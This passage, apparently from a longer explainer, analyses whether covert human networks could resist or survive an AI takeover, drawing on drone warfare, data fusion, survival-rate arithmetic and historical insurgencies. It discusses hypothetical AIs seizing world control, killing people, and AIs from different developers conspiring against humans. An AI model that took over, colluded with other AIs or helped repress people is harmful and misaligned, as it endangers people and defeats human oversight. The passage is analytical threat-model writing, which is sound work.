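Networks could use AI as well. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone?* examines whether autonomous drones would favour insurgents or governments. Several scholars expect them to help the weaker side, since cheap drones could attack expensive targets in large numbers. The article argues that surveillance could favour governments even if the drones were unreliable, because a mistaken sighting does less harm than a mistaken strike. Insurgents also depend more than governments on staying hidden and may struggle to get good parts. The article concludes that there is not enough analysis to predict confidently which side would benefit.

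The imbalance seems clearer for data fusion. A dissident group can download a capable AI model but would still lack a government's camera feeds, phone records and data centres. Amodei argues that people can counter powerful AI only with comparably powerful AI. He adds that even if several countries had such AI and none could defeat the others, each government could still use it to repress its own population.

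Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more hopeful. In 2025 he replied to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI takes over the world and kills everyone, arguing that other people would meanwhile use AI to strengthen their own defences against hacking, disease and manipulation. He said this would work only under certain conditions, including that the hostile AI does not control all the local forces responsible for physical security.

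Critics answered that surviving the first attack would not be enough. If the hostile AI controlled robot armies built by the United States and China, a country such as France would still have to defeat them. AIs from different developers might also conspire against people. The counterargument is that one of those AIs could gain by informing on the rest, and people could use laws and contracts to make the promised reward credible. Both sides are reasoning about systems that do not exist and have to guess how an AI would bargain.

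People would have the best chance of organising before an AI had full control, provided they recognised the danger. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough, since revolutions can move quickly from apparent quiet to open fighting. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants playing senior US officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to find out who was behind it. Even officials who know their enemy can dismiss good evidence, as happened with the warnings before 7 October 2023.

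### Surviving without being able to resist

Some people might stay free by doing nothing that an AI would notice or care about. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. That many people could keep the species going, but they would be scattered across the world, and most would have no safe way to contact one another, so they would not be a resistance.

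*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article from AISafety.info, an educational website about AI risk, considers the argument that an AI might leave remote communities alone because they pose no threat, at least until they begin to rebuild. It argues that they could still die if the AI covered the land with power stations and factories or used up the resources they lived on. This conclusion assumes a superintelligent AI with complete control and no concern for people.

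Resistance requires people to communicate, gather supplies and act, all of which make them easier to find. *Network Detection Theory and Performance* (2013) suggests that covert groups may be most vulnerable during occasional bursts of contact. The 11 September attackers, for example, held meetings that linked distant parts of their network, then left those links unused.

Suppose a member faces a 2% risk of capture in a quiet month and 20% in a month when the group acts. The chance of staying free for a year is 78% if the group never acts, 64% if it acts once and 7% if it acts every month. Against a human regime, a network might stay inactive for long periods because the regime could lose a war or collapse. Waiting would be less useful against an AI that did not age and had no rivals. Davidson and colleagues think that even human coup leaders might use AI to stay in power indefinitely.

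### Why past survival rates may not apply

The survival rates in earlier sections come from groups that faced human organisations. These organisations ran short of translators, kept secrets from one another and moved their best people to other wars. A group that outlasted them may have benefited from these weaknesses as much as from its own precautions. If an AI removed many of these weaknesses at once, a long record of survival against human opponents would be a poor guide to whether a group would continue to survive.

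Many of the surviving networks also had refuge or support abroad. The Pakistani Taliban crossed into Afghanistan, Uyghur militants fought in Syria, and SOE's circuits depended on supplies from Britain. Such options would still exist under a regime that controlled one country, but not under an AI that controlled the whole world.

Members of a network might also share a weakness that none of them knew about, as Hezbollah's members did with their pagers. The model above treats each member's risk as independent, so it leaves out the chance that many are harmed at once. An AI that could find many hidden weaknesses might wait years to use them, so a network could seem safe for all that time and then be destroyed in a day.

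History also gives some reason to doubt predictions that a new technology will be unbeatable. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, some French naval thinkers in the late nineteenth century expected small, cheap torpedo boats to make large warships too vulnerable. Navies responded with nets, faster-firing guns and a new kind of ship, the destroyer. But those navies had shipyards and years to experiment, while a covert network facing a much more capable AI might have very little time to learn from its mistakes.
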